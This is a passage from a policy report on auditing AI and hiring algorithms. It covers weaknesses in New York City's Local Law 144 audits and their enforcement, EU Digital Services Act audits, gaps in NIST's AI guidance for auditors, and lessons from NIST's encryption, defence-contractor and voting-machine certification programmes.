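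About 16 percent of the audit reports used "test data" instead of data from real applicants. The rules allow this when an employer has too few past applicants, but they don't specify how to create the test data. In one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit couldn't show how the software treats applicants. In another, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

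Even the reports based on real applicants could be hard to interpret. Employers may pool their data with those of other companies that use the same tool, so a report on the pharmacy chain's website might include very little data on the chain's own applicants. Several employers' reports on tools from HireVue, the recruitment company, appeared to include results from the same analysis. Auditors also calculated the ratio in different ways. If the benchmark is the group with the highest selection rate, no ratio can exceed 1, but 54 percent of the audits had at least one that did. This generally happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the benchmark, for instance whether a very small group could.

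None of the audits that one auditor published had "failed" in any respect, although some lacked information on the race or sex of most applicants. The researchers found 2024 reports matching only 13 of the 25 from 2023, and some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address.

### The state checks the city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published an audit of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the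 companies' audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but callers had trouble reaching it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75 percent of the calls never got through to the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Rejected applicants may also not know that the employer used any software, which makes it hard for them to complain.

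Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. By their account, DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals matter more than most of the recommendations it accepted, because handling complaints better won't help much if almost nobody complains.

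It is also unclear whether the law lets DCWP investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote that it does not, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the department could act without a complaint but rarely did.

Enforcement may become stricter, though so far the city has only made plans and added resources. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), which advises companies to list the hiring tools they use, the department also has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. New York City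 Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees, which could fill some of the gaps in the evidence.

Burrows warns that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against practices that disadvantage a group without a good job-related reason. The four-fifths rule grew out of that protection. If the protection weakens, employers will face less legal risk from publishing a low ratio, but they will also have less reason to correct it.

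### Yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

The Digital Services Act imposes a much stronger duty than Local Law 144. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) gives both laws as examples of compulsory independent auditing. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can't decide for itself that it is exempt, because the European Commission designates the services covered. These are online platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

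Each of these services must pay an outside firm to check every year whether it meets the Act's obligations, which range from handling complaints to reducing risks to society. The service must give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. In the 12 months before the audit, the firm can't have sold the company other services related to the matters being audited, and it can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, so the conflict of interest seen in Gujarat's pollution audits remains.

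The auditors have to provide reasonable assurance, the higher of the two usual levels. Their opinion is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless it is positive without comments, the company has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditors' recommendations, or to justify not doing so. It must later publish the audit report and its response, though it may remove confidential information. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. Most of these provisions have no equivalent in New York's law.

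The criteria are much less developed than the procedure. Some duties are easy to check, such as keeping a public archive of the advertisements a platform has shown. Others are open to interpretation, such as the duty to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the serious risks a platform has identified, including risks to children. The Act sets no measurable threshold for these measures, so auditors have to develop their own criteria.

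Suppose two platforms take the same steps to keep videos about extreme dieting away from teenagers. The first platform's auditor might check that it assessed the risk, chose measures and reviewed them on schedule. The second platform's auditor might set up test accounts posing as 14-year-olds and count how many of these videos they receive. The first auditor could give a positive opinion and the second a negative one, both with reasonable assurance. A parent who compared the two reports would wrongly conclude that the first platform was safer.

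The second firm would also have to decide how many harmful videos are too many, and the platform could challenge any number the firm made up. Requiring reasonable assurance doesn't solve this problem.

Auditors also had little opportunity to apply lessons from one regime to the other. Groves and colleagues noted that, at the time of their interviews, the management consulting firms offering audits under the European law were not working under New York's.

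### Which failures better standards could have prevented

Better technical standards would have prevented some of these failures, but not the ones that did the most damage in New York.

| Failure | Main cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| New York employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them | Weak duty | A public register of hiring tools, including those an employer considers exempt |
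| Vendors hold the data but have no duty to share them | Weak duty | A duty on vendors to cooperate |
| An employer can keep using a tool with very low ratios | Weak duty | A duty to investigate and explain low ratios |
| Random test scores, and ratios that ignore missing applicants | Missing standard | Rules for creating test data and reporting uncertainty |
| Different benchmark groups in different audits | Missing standard | Exact definitions with worked examples |
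| Disagreement about whether auditors may advise clients | Missing standard | A list of services that auditors can't combine |
| Complaints that never reach DCWP, and violations it overlooks | Weak enforcement | More staff, inspections without complaints, and published penalties |
| European auditors have to create their own criteria for open-ended duties | Missing standard | Shared criteria and tests for each duty |

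If New York had adopted an excellent auditing standard in 2023, the 18 reports that Wright and colleagues found would have been more accurate and easier to compare, but employers could still have declared themselves exempt or kept bad results private. Stricter methods might have reduced the number of published reports by exposing more low ratios. In Europe, large platforms can't opt out, so a shared standard could improve every audit.

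A pass mark alone wouldn't have solved New York's problem either. If the law had banned tools with ratios below 0.8, employers would have had another reason to claim an exemption, and auditors would have faced more pressure to choose favourable data. Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring employers to register a compliant audit with the enforcement agency before using a tool. This would make missing audits easier to spot, but the agency would still have to find employers that wrongly claimed to be exempt.

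Standards can help enforcers as well as auditors. When the city and the state reviewed the same 32 companies, the city found one problem and the state found 17, which suggests that they weren't applying the same test. But according to the Comptroller, DCWP didn't use the "Enforcement Workbook" it already had for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, which was available to help.

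## What NIST has published for auditors, and what is missing

New York's auditors disagreed about test data and benchmark groups partly because they had no technical standard to follow. NIST has published a lot of guidance on AI since 2023, but mostly for companies that want to manage their own risks. An auditor therefore has to work out which parts she can check and what she still has to invent.

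### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's main publication on the subject is the AI Risk Management Framework, released on 26 January 2023. Congress had called for it in a 2020 law, and NIST held three public workshops and took comments on two drafts. The framework is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector. It groups the work of managing risk into four functions, which the pharmacy chain could apply to its chatbot as follows:

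- Govern: the chain writes its policies, decides how much risk it will accept and names the pharmacist who approves new versions.
- Map: it works out what the chatbot is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
- Measure: it tests the chatbot for those harms and tracks the results.
- Manage: it decides which problems to fix first, and when to switch the chatbot off.

Govern covers the whole organisation, while the chain would carry out the other three functions for each AI system. NIST divides the functions into categories and then into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome an organisation should achieve, not a step it should take. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) quotes subcategory GOVERN 1.1: "Legal and regulatory requirements involving AI are understood, managed, and documented."

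If the pharmacy chain claimed to have achieved this, one auditor might accept a lawyer's memo listing the relevant pharmacy and privacy laws. Another might interview the engineers, find that they have never heard of the rules on prescription records, and conclude that the chain doesn't understand its legal requirements. Neither would be wrong, because the wording doesn't specify whose understanding counts, how recent the documents must be, or what would show that a requirement was "managed". Two competent auditors could disagree on the same evidence, so GOVERN 1.1 isn't yet a criterion.

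The safety outcomes are even harder to audit. Under MEASURE 2.6, an organisation should demonstrate that its system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its risk tolerance. NIST deliberately doesn't prescribe a tolerance, so the pharmacy chain could choose a lax one and meet it, as it could under ISO/IEC 42001.

NIST has a good reason for not setting a single limit on errors in the framework: a hospital, a bank and a toy company can all use it, and no one limit would make sense for all three. NIST also meant the framework as guidance, not as an audit standard. But when a company advertises that it "complies with the NIST framework", an auditor cannot confirm or refute the claim without first writing her own criteria.

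### How the financial sector made the framework checkable

Banks and insurers have gone further towards criteria that can be checked. On 19 February 2026 the U.S. Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which adapts NIST's framework to the financial sector (*Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*). It is published by the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations. More than 100 financial organisations helped develop it, as did NIST.

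The Institute kept NIST's functions, categories and subcategories and added 230 "control objectives" beneath them, a little over three per subcategory on average. A control objective is a policy, process or operational step that reduces a risk. The govern function has 81, map 47, measure 59 and manage 43. A separate reference guide gives five example controls for each objective, along with examples of evidence that a control is working.

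The added detail makes a real difference to GOVERN 1.1. The last row of this table shows how the pharmacy chain might add still more.

| Level | Requirement | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| NIST subcategory GOVERN 1.1 | The organisation understands, manages and documents its legal requirements | Whether relevant documents exist |
| Control objective GV-1.1.1 | It identifies and monitors the laws, contracts and sector rules that apply, builds them into its policies and operations, and verifies compliance as they change | Whether policies and daily practice changed when the law did |
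| A criterion for the pharmacy chain | A named lawyer reviews every change in pharmacy or privacy law within 30 days, and the chain updates the chatbot before the change takes effect | The dates of each legal change, review and update over the past year |

From the control objective, an auditor knows that a memo written two years ago isn't enough, but she still has to decide how quickly the organisation should respond to a new law. The chain's own criterion sets that time limit. She could then list the year's legal changes herself and check every date, and a second auditor with the same records would reach the same answer.

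An organisation fills in a questionnaire about its use of AI, which places it in one of four stages and determines how many of the 230 objectives it has to meet. Only 21 apply at the "initial" stage, and all 230 apply at the "embedded" stage. This spares a small credit union a lot of unnecessary work, but it also gives a large bank a reason to understate how much it relies on AI. An auditor should therefore check the questionnaire first, because a bank that had placed itself a stage too low could meet every objective on its list and still lack controls it needs.

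The financial framework isn't mandatory (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026). KPMG, which contributed to the framework and sells related services, cautions that the example controls and evidence don't guarantee that a firm meets its regulatory duties. Regulators can write their own instructions, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has done so for its examiners. The OCC's framework (OCC, 2026) has separate components for testing, auditability and internal audit, as well as illustrative controls.

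Another way to make NIST's outcomes checkable is to match them with controls that auditors already use. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2025) does this for a large catalogue of security and privacy controls. For example, it pairs NIST's outcome about having effective policies on AI risk with a control about publishing cybersecurity and data protection documents. But it labels the relationship "intersects with", meaning the two only overlap. A company could pass an audit of that control with documents on passwords and nothing on AI, so a buyer shouldn't treat a long table of such matches as evidence that the company has achieved NIST's outcomes.

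The financial sector had advantages that other industries lack, including experienced supervisors and a coalition that already maintained a shared set of cybersecurity controls. The pharmacy chain could borrow many of the 230 objectives, since keeping up with the law is much the same task in any business, but it would have to write its own controls for medical advice.

### Where the revision stands

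NIST is revising the framework, but no new version had appeared by early December 2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing these would change the topics the framework covers but wouldn't make GOVERN 1.1 any easier to audit. The changes could matter to an auditor who examines bias, because version 1.0, published in 2023, lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Until NIST publishes the revision, an auditor who relies on version 1.0 should name it in her report.

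NIST is adding to the framework through profiles, which adapt it to a particular technology or sector. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. Operators of power grids or water systems don't yet have a finished profile.

### The Generative AI Profile and a list of attacks

The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 is the most useful profile for auditing a chatbot. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including "confabulation", NIST's term for false content that a system presents with confidence. It also suggests just over 200 actions, arranged under the framework's subcategories.

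An auditor can use the 12 risks to decide what to examine. She may already have planned to test the pharmacy chatbot for false statements about doses, and the list would remind her to consider data privacy and whether people rely too heavily on a system that sounds human. The suggested actions are less useful as criteria. One is to set minimum performance thresholds and review them before deciding whether to deploy a system. This is good advice, and an auditor could check whether the chain had followed it, but the chain would still choose the thresholds.

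For security testing, NIST has drafted SP 2400-102, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce the damage. It concentrates on AI agents. NIST (2026) released the draft on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December. The catalogue sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur. A red team could use it to list which kinds of attack it tried and which it left out, which would tell readers much more than a report that it "tried prompt attacks". NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI systems.

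### Two drafts on their way to becoming standards

NIST's "zero drafts" are the closest it has come to writing an AI standard that an auditor could apply. A zero draft is a detailed proposal that NIST writes with public input and then hands to a private standards organisation. NIST started the pilot project in March 2025 because people had told it that AI standards took too long to develop and involved too few kinds of expert. It chose two topics, documentation and testing.

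The documentation draft is further along. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides templates for describing datasets and models to the public. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, as ISO does. Developers don't have to follow it, but if one claims to conform, an auditor can check the claim against each "shall".

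One of these requirements is that the developer give enough information for a reader to tell whether a particular model is the one described. This would help with a problem that affects every audit. An auditor could use the information to check that the model behind the pharmacy chatbot is the one its maker tested.

Of the basic template's eight main fields for a model, only the one that identifies the model is compulsory. Governance is recommended, and the other six, including training, intended use and evaluation, are optional. A developer could therefore truthfully claim to conform by publishing a document that identifies its model precisely but contains no test results.

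Amironesei and Dunietz kept the template flexible so that it would work everywhere, and they let anyone create a stricter "profile" of it. A health regulator, for instance, could write one that required evaluation results for medical chatbots. NIST supplies default profiles that are stricter than the template. A developer that claims conformity has to state whether it means the template or a particular profile, and a buyer who misses that distinction could easily think the developer has met stricter requirements than it has.

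The draft covers datasets and models but not whole systems. It defines a model as only the architecture and the weights, which excludes the pharmacy chain's instructions, filters and reference documents. NIST left out whole systems because their documentation is less mature and because it found no principled way to include some of the surrounding components and leave out others. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports the center's objections that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, and that researchers have already proposed several ways to document systems. The objection is strong for audits of products, because a filter can determine whether a customer ever sees a lethal dose, and even a perfect description of the model would not mention the filter.

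The testing draft will be more general. Testing methods are changing too quickly for NIST to prescribe any, so it proposed a high-level framework for designing tests. In July 2026 the draft was still an outline. If it becomes a standard in that form, an auditor could use it to check whether a company chose its tests in an orderly way, but not whether the tests were good.

Both drafts are also far from becoming international standards. NIST took comments on the documentation draft until 16 September 2026 and plans to submit the final text to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the international group for AI standards. INCITS/AI would have to propose the text, the international group would have to accept it, and other countries could then change it. NIST expects to be "just one voice among many" from that point on.

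### Tests with ordinary users and hidden data

NIST also runs its own tests. On 28 May 2024, it launched ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) to study what happens when people use AI systems in realistic settings. The programme combines three kinds of testing. In model testing, evaluators check whether a system can do what its maker claims. Red teams then try to make it fail. In field testing, people use it much as they would in everyday life.

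The pilot used harmless stand-ins for risky situations. In one scenario, a system had to discuss television series without revealing the plot, as a stand-in for protecting confidential information. This lets researchers study failures without exposing real secrets. But a person trying to extract a plot has less at stake than one seeking medical records, and may give up sooner.

For the pharmacy auditor, the field tests are the most useful part of ARIA's design. She could give 200 customers a realistic problem, such as a feverish child and two half-empty bottles of medicine, and record what they ask and what dose they decide to give. She would find mistakes that a list of written questions would miss, but she couldn't precisely estimate the rate of a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations.

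In August 2026 NIST released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for designing such assessments. It has four stages and works for many kinds of AI, from simple statistical models to agents. An evaluator starts with what the organisation wants to know, then chooses test events and tools that produce data on it. The method suits a company with an unusual product. It is less suited to comparing companies, because two auditors who tailor their tests to two pharmacy chatbots may get results that can't be compared.

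In the AI Technology Evaluation, by contrast, everyone submits a model to the same tests, and NIST keeps the test data private. Outside organisations can supply the data. For example, an association of pharmacists might provide a private set of dosing questions and learn how leading models performed without running the tests itself. NIST plans to publish a leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores and their uncertainty.

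The evaluation is still very small. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), it started on 24 July with results from a single model and three image-analysis tests, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests, but in the current phase it will accept only a "very limited number" of new tests and models. NIST's *FAQs* warn that a model's results on these tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to others, and that NIST doesn't endorse products. The pharmacy chain would therefore learn little about a model's dosing advice from a good score. Even a future test on medicines would measure the underlying model without the chain's instructions and filters.

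Outsiders can also contribute to NIST's work through its AI Consortium. It began in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations, and has task groups as of 2026. Auditors who take part may learn which methods NIST and other members are considering, but they can't use a task group's discussions as audit criteria until someone turns them into a published document.

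### What the face recognition tests do well

NIST has measured AI systems for decades, in fields including speech, computer vision and robotics. Its face recognition tests are the best example of this work. Developers from any country can send NIST their software, which NIST runs on its own computers using photographs that the developers never see. This prevents developers from training on the test and gives the people in the photographs some privacy. NIST has accepted submissions continuously since 2017 and limits how often each developer may send a new version. Without that limit, a developer could submit dozens of slightly different versions and keep whichever one happened to score best.

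Software that checks whether two photographs show the same person can wrongly match photographs of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false non-match). The software calculates a similarity score, and the user sets a threshold above which the score counts as a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches. A developer could therefore make either error rate look excellent by choosing a convenient threshold. NIST prevents this by fixing the false match rate, for example at one in a million, and comparing the products' false non-match rates.

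NIST can measure such rare errors because it can compare each photograph with many others. One photograph each of 10,000 people gives about 50 million pairs (10,000 × 9,999 / 2). These comparisons aren't fully independent, since each face appears in thousands of them, but they are far more informative than a few thousand trials. NIST also knows who is in each photograph, so a computer can mark every answer. The pharmacy auditor, by contrast, has to pay for each new scenario and needs pharmacists to judge the answers.

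Repeated testing also shows how a technology changes. In searches of a database of about 12 million people, the best software failed to find the right person 4 percent of the time in 2014 and 0.2 percent in 2018.

NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences in face recognition used about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. It found that false match rates differed between racial groups by up to a hundredfold. This matters because most users set one threshold for everybody. With a hundredfold gap, a threshold that produces one false match in 100,000 comparisons for one group produces one in 1,000 for another. The gaps varied greatly between products. Some software developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data may have been part of the cause, although the study didn't establish this.

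These results are historical, but NIST continues to publish results for individual algorithms, including error rates for different groups. Buyers should look up results for the exact version and kind of photograph they plan to use, because software that does well on visa portraits may do worse on photographs taken in poor light.

The tests also have limits that better measurement wouldn't remove. NIST doesn't set a pass mark, so a police force or an airport has to decide which error rates it can accept. NIST tests the software that a developer submits, so an auditor still has to confirm that the customer received the same version. A laboratory test also doesn't show what a detective will do with a list of possible matches.

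### Which steps of an audit still lack guidance

The clearest gap in NIST's work on AI is the lack of pass or fail criteria. The framework lets each organisation decide its own risk tolerance, the Generative AI Profile lets it choose the thresholds, and the face recognition tests report error rates without setting a pass mark. NIST can fairly reply that limits would be premature in many areas, since consistent evaluation practices are "only beginning to emerge", as it wrote when it released AI 800-2, its draft on benchmark tests. A measurement agency also has no special authority to decide how much harm is acceptable. NIST could still specify how to state a limit and how to test whether a product meets it.

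None of these publications sets out what an AI auditor must know or how to test that knowledge, which is also a gap. The framework does address independence. Under MEASURE 1.3, an organisation should involve independent assessors or internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system. The pharmacy chain could satisfy this by having an engineer from another team assess the system, but that engineer would still share the chain's interest in a good result.

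NIST's drafts partly cover how to write an audit report. The draft on benchmarks includes advice on reporting results, and the documentation draft gives developers a structure for describing their models. An auditor could reuse much of both, but neither includes a standard way to report an overall conclusion, a disagreement with the company, or evidence the company refused to share.

| Audit step | Most relevant NIST work | What is missing |
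|---|---|---|
| Deciding the scope | The framework's map function; Generative AI Profile | Rules on which systems and parts of an organisation an audit must cover |
| Setting criteria | AI Risk Management Framework | Pass marks, and a standard way to write them |
| Getting access | Documentation draft (AI 300-1), for public information only | The minimum access for each level of assurance, and limits on redaction |
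| Testing the system | AI 800-2 (draft) and AI 800-3 on benchmarks; SP 2400-801 (draft) on uplift; SP 2400-102 (draft) on attacks; AI 200-2 (draft) on custom tests; ARIA; AI Technology Evaluation | Settled methods for whole products and for rare, serious failures |
| Examining the organisation | The framework's govern and manage functions | Checkable controls for most sectors outside finance |
| Reporting | AI 800-2 (draft), for test results | Standard forms of conclusion, and rules for disclosing missing evidence |
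| Checking again | AI 800-4, on the problems of monitoring | Agreed triggers and deadlines for a new audit |
| Choosing an auditor | A brief mention of independent assessors in the framework | Qualifications, a way to test them, and rules on conflicts of interest |

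## How NIST has turned practice into checkable standards in other fields

Other fields once had the same gaps as AI auditing. NIST helped close them for encryption products, defence contractors' computer security and voting machines, so testers in those fields can now look up what to check and how. But all three programmes had problems, including long queues, high costs and tests that missed serious flaws.

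### From shared terms to a legal requirement

A practice usually becomes a checkable requirement in seven steps, though not always in this order.

| Step | What it would mean for the pharmacy chatbot | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | One definition of a "dangerous answer" | NIST, ISO, professional bodies |
| Agreed measurement methods | The same rules for choosing questions and grading answers | NIST, with researchers and industry |
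| Comparison between laboratories | Several laboratories test the same frozen copy of the chatbot | NIST or another neutral organiser |
| Guidance | A manual on when and how to test | NIST |
| Consensus standard | Developers, pharmacists and patients' groups agree on requirements | ISO, or US bodies that ANSI has accredited |
| Accredited assessors | An outside body checks that laboratories and auditors are competent | NIST in some fields, private accreditors in others |
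| Law or contract | A regulator or an insurer insists on a pass | Legislatures, regulators, buyers |

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private non-profit that accredits the US organisations that write standards and represents the country in ISO. It doesn't write standards itself. NIST staff join many of the committees that write consensus standards, but they don't control the outcome. NIST also accredits laboratories through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), which examines their staff, equipment and methods.

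Comparing laboratories shows whether a method gives consistent results when different people use it. Suppose five laboratories each ask the same fixed version of a chatbot 3,000 questions, and its true rate of dangerous answers is 1 percent. Each laboratory should find about 30, and if the counts differ only by chance, 95 percent of them should fall between roughly 19 and 41. A laboratory that finds six is probably choosing questions or grading answers differently. The organiser can then find out why before any company's product depends on the result.

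In AI, NIST has worked mostly on terms, measurement and guidance. According to its standards page, it has also coordinated federal agencies' work on AI standards and published "crosswalks" that match its risk framework with ISO/IEC standards. A crosswalk helps a company that already follows one document find the corresponding parts of the other, but it doesn't add a requirement that an auditor could check.

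The three older programmes divide the work in different ways.

| | Encryption products | Defence contractors | Voting systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the requirements | NIST, following an ISO/IEC standard | NIST | A committee chaired by NIST's director drafts them, and the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) adopts them |
| Who tests | Private laboratories | Contractors themselves, private assessors and some government teams | Private laboratories |
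| Who accredits the testers | NVLAP | The Cyber AB, a non-profit | The EAC, after an NVLAP assessment |
| Who gives the verdict | NIST and its Canadian partner | The assessor, or the contractor in a self-assessment | The EAC |
| Who enforces | Federal agencies, as buyers | The Department of Defense, through contracts | States that require testing or certification |

### Encryption products and the queue for validation

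A cryptographic module is the hardware or software in a product that encrypts data and protects the keys. When US agencies encrypt sensitive information, they must use modules validated under Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140. The current version, FIPS 140-3, follows the international standards ISO/IEC 19790 and 24759, according to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*.

Some of the tests leave almost no room for disagreement. The laboratory gives the module a key and a message, then compares the encrypted result with the correct one. Any laboratory would fail the module for a single wrong bit. Other requirements, such as that the module's random numbers be unpredictable enough, need more judgement.

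The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, just as the pharmacy chain would choose its auditor. But the laboratory can't approve the module itself. It sends its report to a validation programme that NIST runs with Canada, and the programme's reviewers question the laboratory before they approve the module. An approved module stays on a public list of active modules for five years.

This extra check became a bottleneck. In June 2022, NIST acknowledged a "significant backlog". *The NCCoE’s Automation of the CMVP* (2024), by the testing laboratory atsec, describes the interim certificates NIST was offering two years later, which lasted two years and followed a less rigorous review. In September 2025, 236 modules were in process, and the programme had issued seven validations in August and September. At that rate, clearing the 236 modules would have taken more than five years, which is longer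 than a certificate lasts. Lawlor (2025), in slides for the testing company Lightship Security, estimated that about 15 people worked on the programme.

The queue has shrunk since then. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 24 November 2026 had 182 modules. Of the 174 it named, only 12 were waiting for a first review, and eight of those had joined since late October. About 50 were waiting for a laboratory to answer the reviewers' comments, so NIST isn't the only source of delay. An Intel module that reached the final stage in May had waited 250 days for its first review, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

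Validation is still slow and expensive. The vendor SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and it was still on NIST's list six months later. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* puts the cost at $200,000 or more and the total time at 18 to 30 months. The time estimate assumes a queue of almost two years, which no longer matches NIST's list.

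NIST (2025) called the process "heavily manual" and said it did not match the speed of the industry. Its remedy is to have laboratories submit test evidence in a structured form that computers can help check. NIST (2026) published a draft guide to this in April. The approach suits encryption because many test results are clearly right or wrong. It would help less with a report on whether a chatbot's advice was safe.

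A second difficulty, which faster reviews won't remove, is that a certificate covers only one version of a module. When a vendor repairs a security hole, it creates a new version, and an agency may have to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a repaired one still awaiting approval. AI products change even more often than encryption software.

A laboratory can also correctly confirm that a product meets a bad requirement. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the National Security Agency had helped develop. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the agency had built in a secret weakness, and NIST withdrew its approval. Until then, a module could pass its tests by implementing the generator exactly as NIST had specified.

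### Defence contractors and the suspended audits

NIST's Special Publication (SP) 800-171 tells contractors how to protect sensitive but unclassified government information. Revision 2 has 110 requirements, and a companion document, SP 800-171A, breaks them down into 320 assessment objectives. For example, one requirement is multi-factor authentication, which means proving your identity in at least two ways, such as a password and a code from a phone. The companion divides this into four objectives:

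- The company has identified its privileged accounts, such as those of system administrators.
- Privileged accounts need multi-factor authentication when someone logs in directly at the machine.
- Privileged accounts need it over a network.
- Ordinary accounts need it over a network.

For each requirement, SP 800-171A also suggests which records an assessor can examine, whom to interview and what to test. Two assessors could still disagree about a borderline case, but they would have far less to disagree about than if they were assessing GOVERN 1.1, the outcome in NIST's AI framework about understanding legal requirements.

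Contractors' reports on their own compliance remained unreliable even when the requirements were clear. The Department of Defense announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to move away from "self-attestation", according to its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2023). One contractor, LOGZONE, agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had failed to put required controls in place. Government assessors had scored it at −170 on a scale from −203 to 110, according to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026). Contractors' own scores reached a record high that summer, but *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that many contractors doubted them.

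The Cyber AB (2026), which accredits the private assessors, admits that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside assessments that followed. It adds that security staff who report a fault to their managers may seem to be confessing to poor work. The Cyber AB has an interest in outside audits, but its admission about its own self-assessments is unflattering.

The Department of War planned to start requiring an outside assessment for many contracts on 10 November 2026, but it suspended that phase on 13 July. Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) attributes the suspension to prohibitive costs for small businesses and a shortage of assessors. Contractors must still meet NIST SP 800-171, but Department of War's *About CMMC* says the department will rely on self-assessments and selected government checks during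 its review. By late October, its task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

The shortage of assessment firms was real, but it wasn't the only obstacle. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 companies needed an audit and that there were roughly 100 accredited assessment firms. According to ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck*, these firms had capacity for 1,496 certifications in February but completed only 125, because too few contractors were ready for an audit. Even at full capacity, the firms could have certified only about 54,000 companies in three years (36 × 1,496). Because a certificate lasts three years, they could never have kept 100,000 companies certified at that capacity.

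The department also cited estimates that the route with an outside audit cost a small business about $593,800, and the route with a self-assessment $388,600. If those figures are right, dropping the audit saves about a third of the cost. The company still pays for most of the work, and the government loses its main independent check on whether the company has done it.

Detailed procedures also created extra work. The Cyber AB says that it had to write documents partly to satisfy assessors' preferred wording, with little benefit to its security. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, complained more broadly that "compliance doesn't equal security," according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. She objected that an assessment describes a single moment, and that CMMC protects data but not the machines on a factory floor.

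Some of that criticism would apply to any audit, but it is hard to judge how much the certificates improved security. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that the department develop measures of CMMC's results, and according to GAO's report, the department agreed. Counting certificates shows how many companies passed, but finding out whether passing helped would require comparing break-ins at certified and uncertified companies of similar size that do similar work.

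### Voting machines that passed their tests

After the disputed 2000 presidential election, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) to adopt guidelines for voting systems, accredit laboratories and certify machines. NIST gives technical advice and assesses the laboratories, but it doesn't decide which machines pass. The guidelines are voluntary at the federal level, and each state decides whether to require certification.

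The guidelines show how a standard can include a numerical limit on errors. The 2005 version set a target of no more than one error in 10 million ballot positions (the places where a voter can make a mark) and a maximum of one in 500,000 during testing. By the formula used for the pharmacy chatbot, a laboratory would need to scan about 1.5 million positions without an error, or 15,000 ballots with 100 positions each, to show with 95 percent confidence that a scanner's error rate was within the maximum. This is manageable because the laboratory marks the ballots itself, so it knows the correct totals.

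Security was much harder to test. In 2007 California commissioned university researchers to examine voting systems from three manufacturers, with access to the source code. They found serious weaknesses in all three, although the systems had passed federal testing. The federal tests had concentrated on whether the machines performed their listed functions, but attackers aren't limited to those functions, a problem that auditors of chatbots also face.

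Testing laboratories could also fall short. In 2006 the EAC declined to give interim accreditation to Ciber, which had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems, because the laboratory couldn't document that it was carrying out all the required tests. This supports accreditation, but many of the machines were already in use by then.

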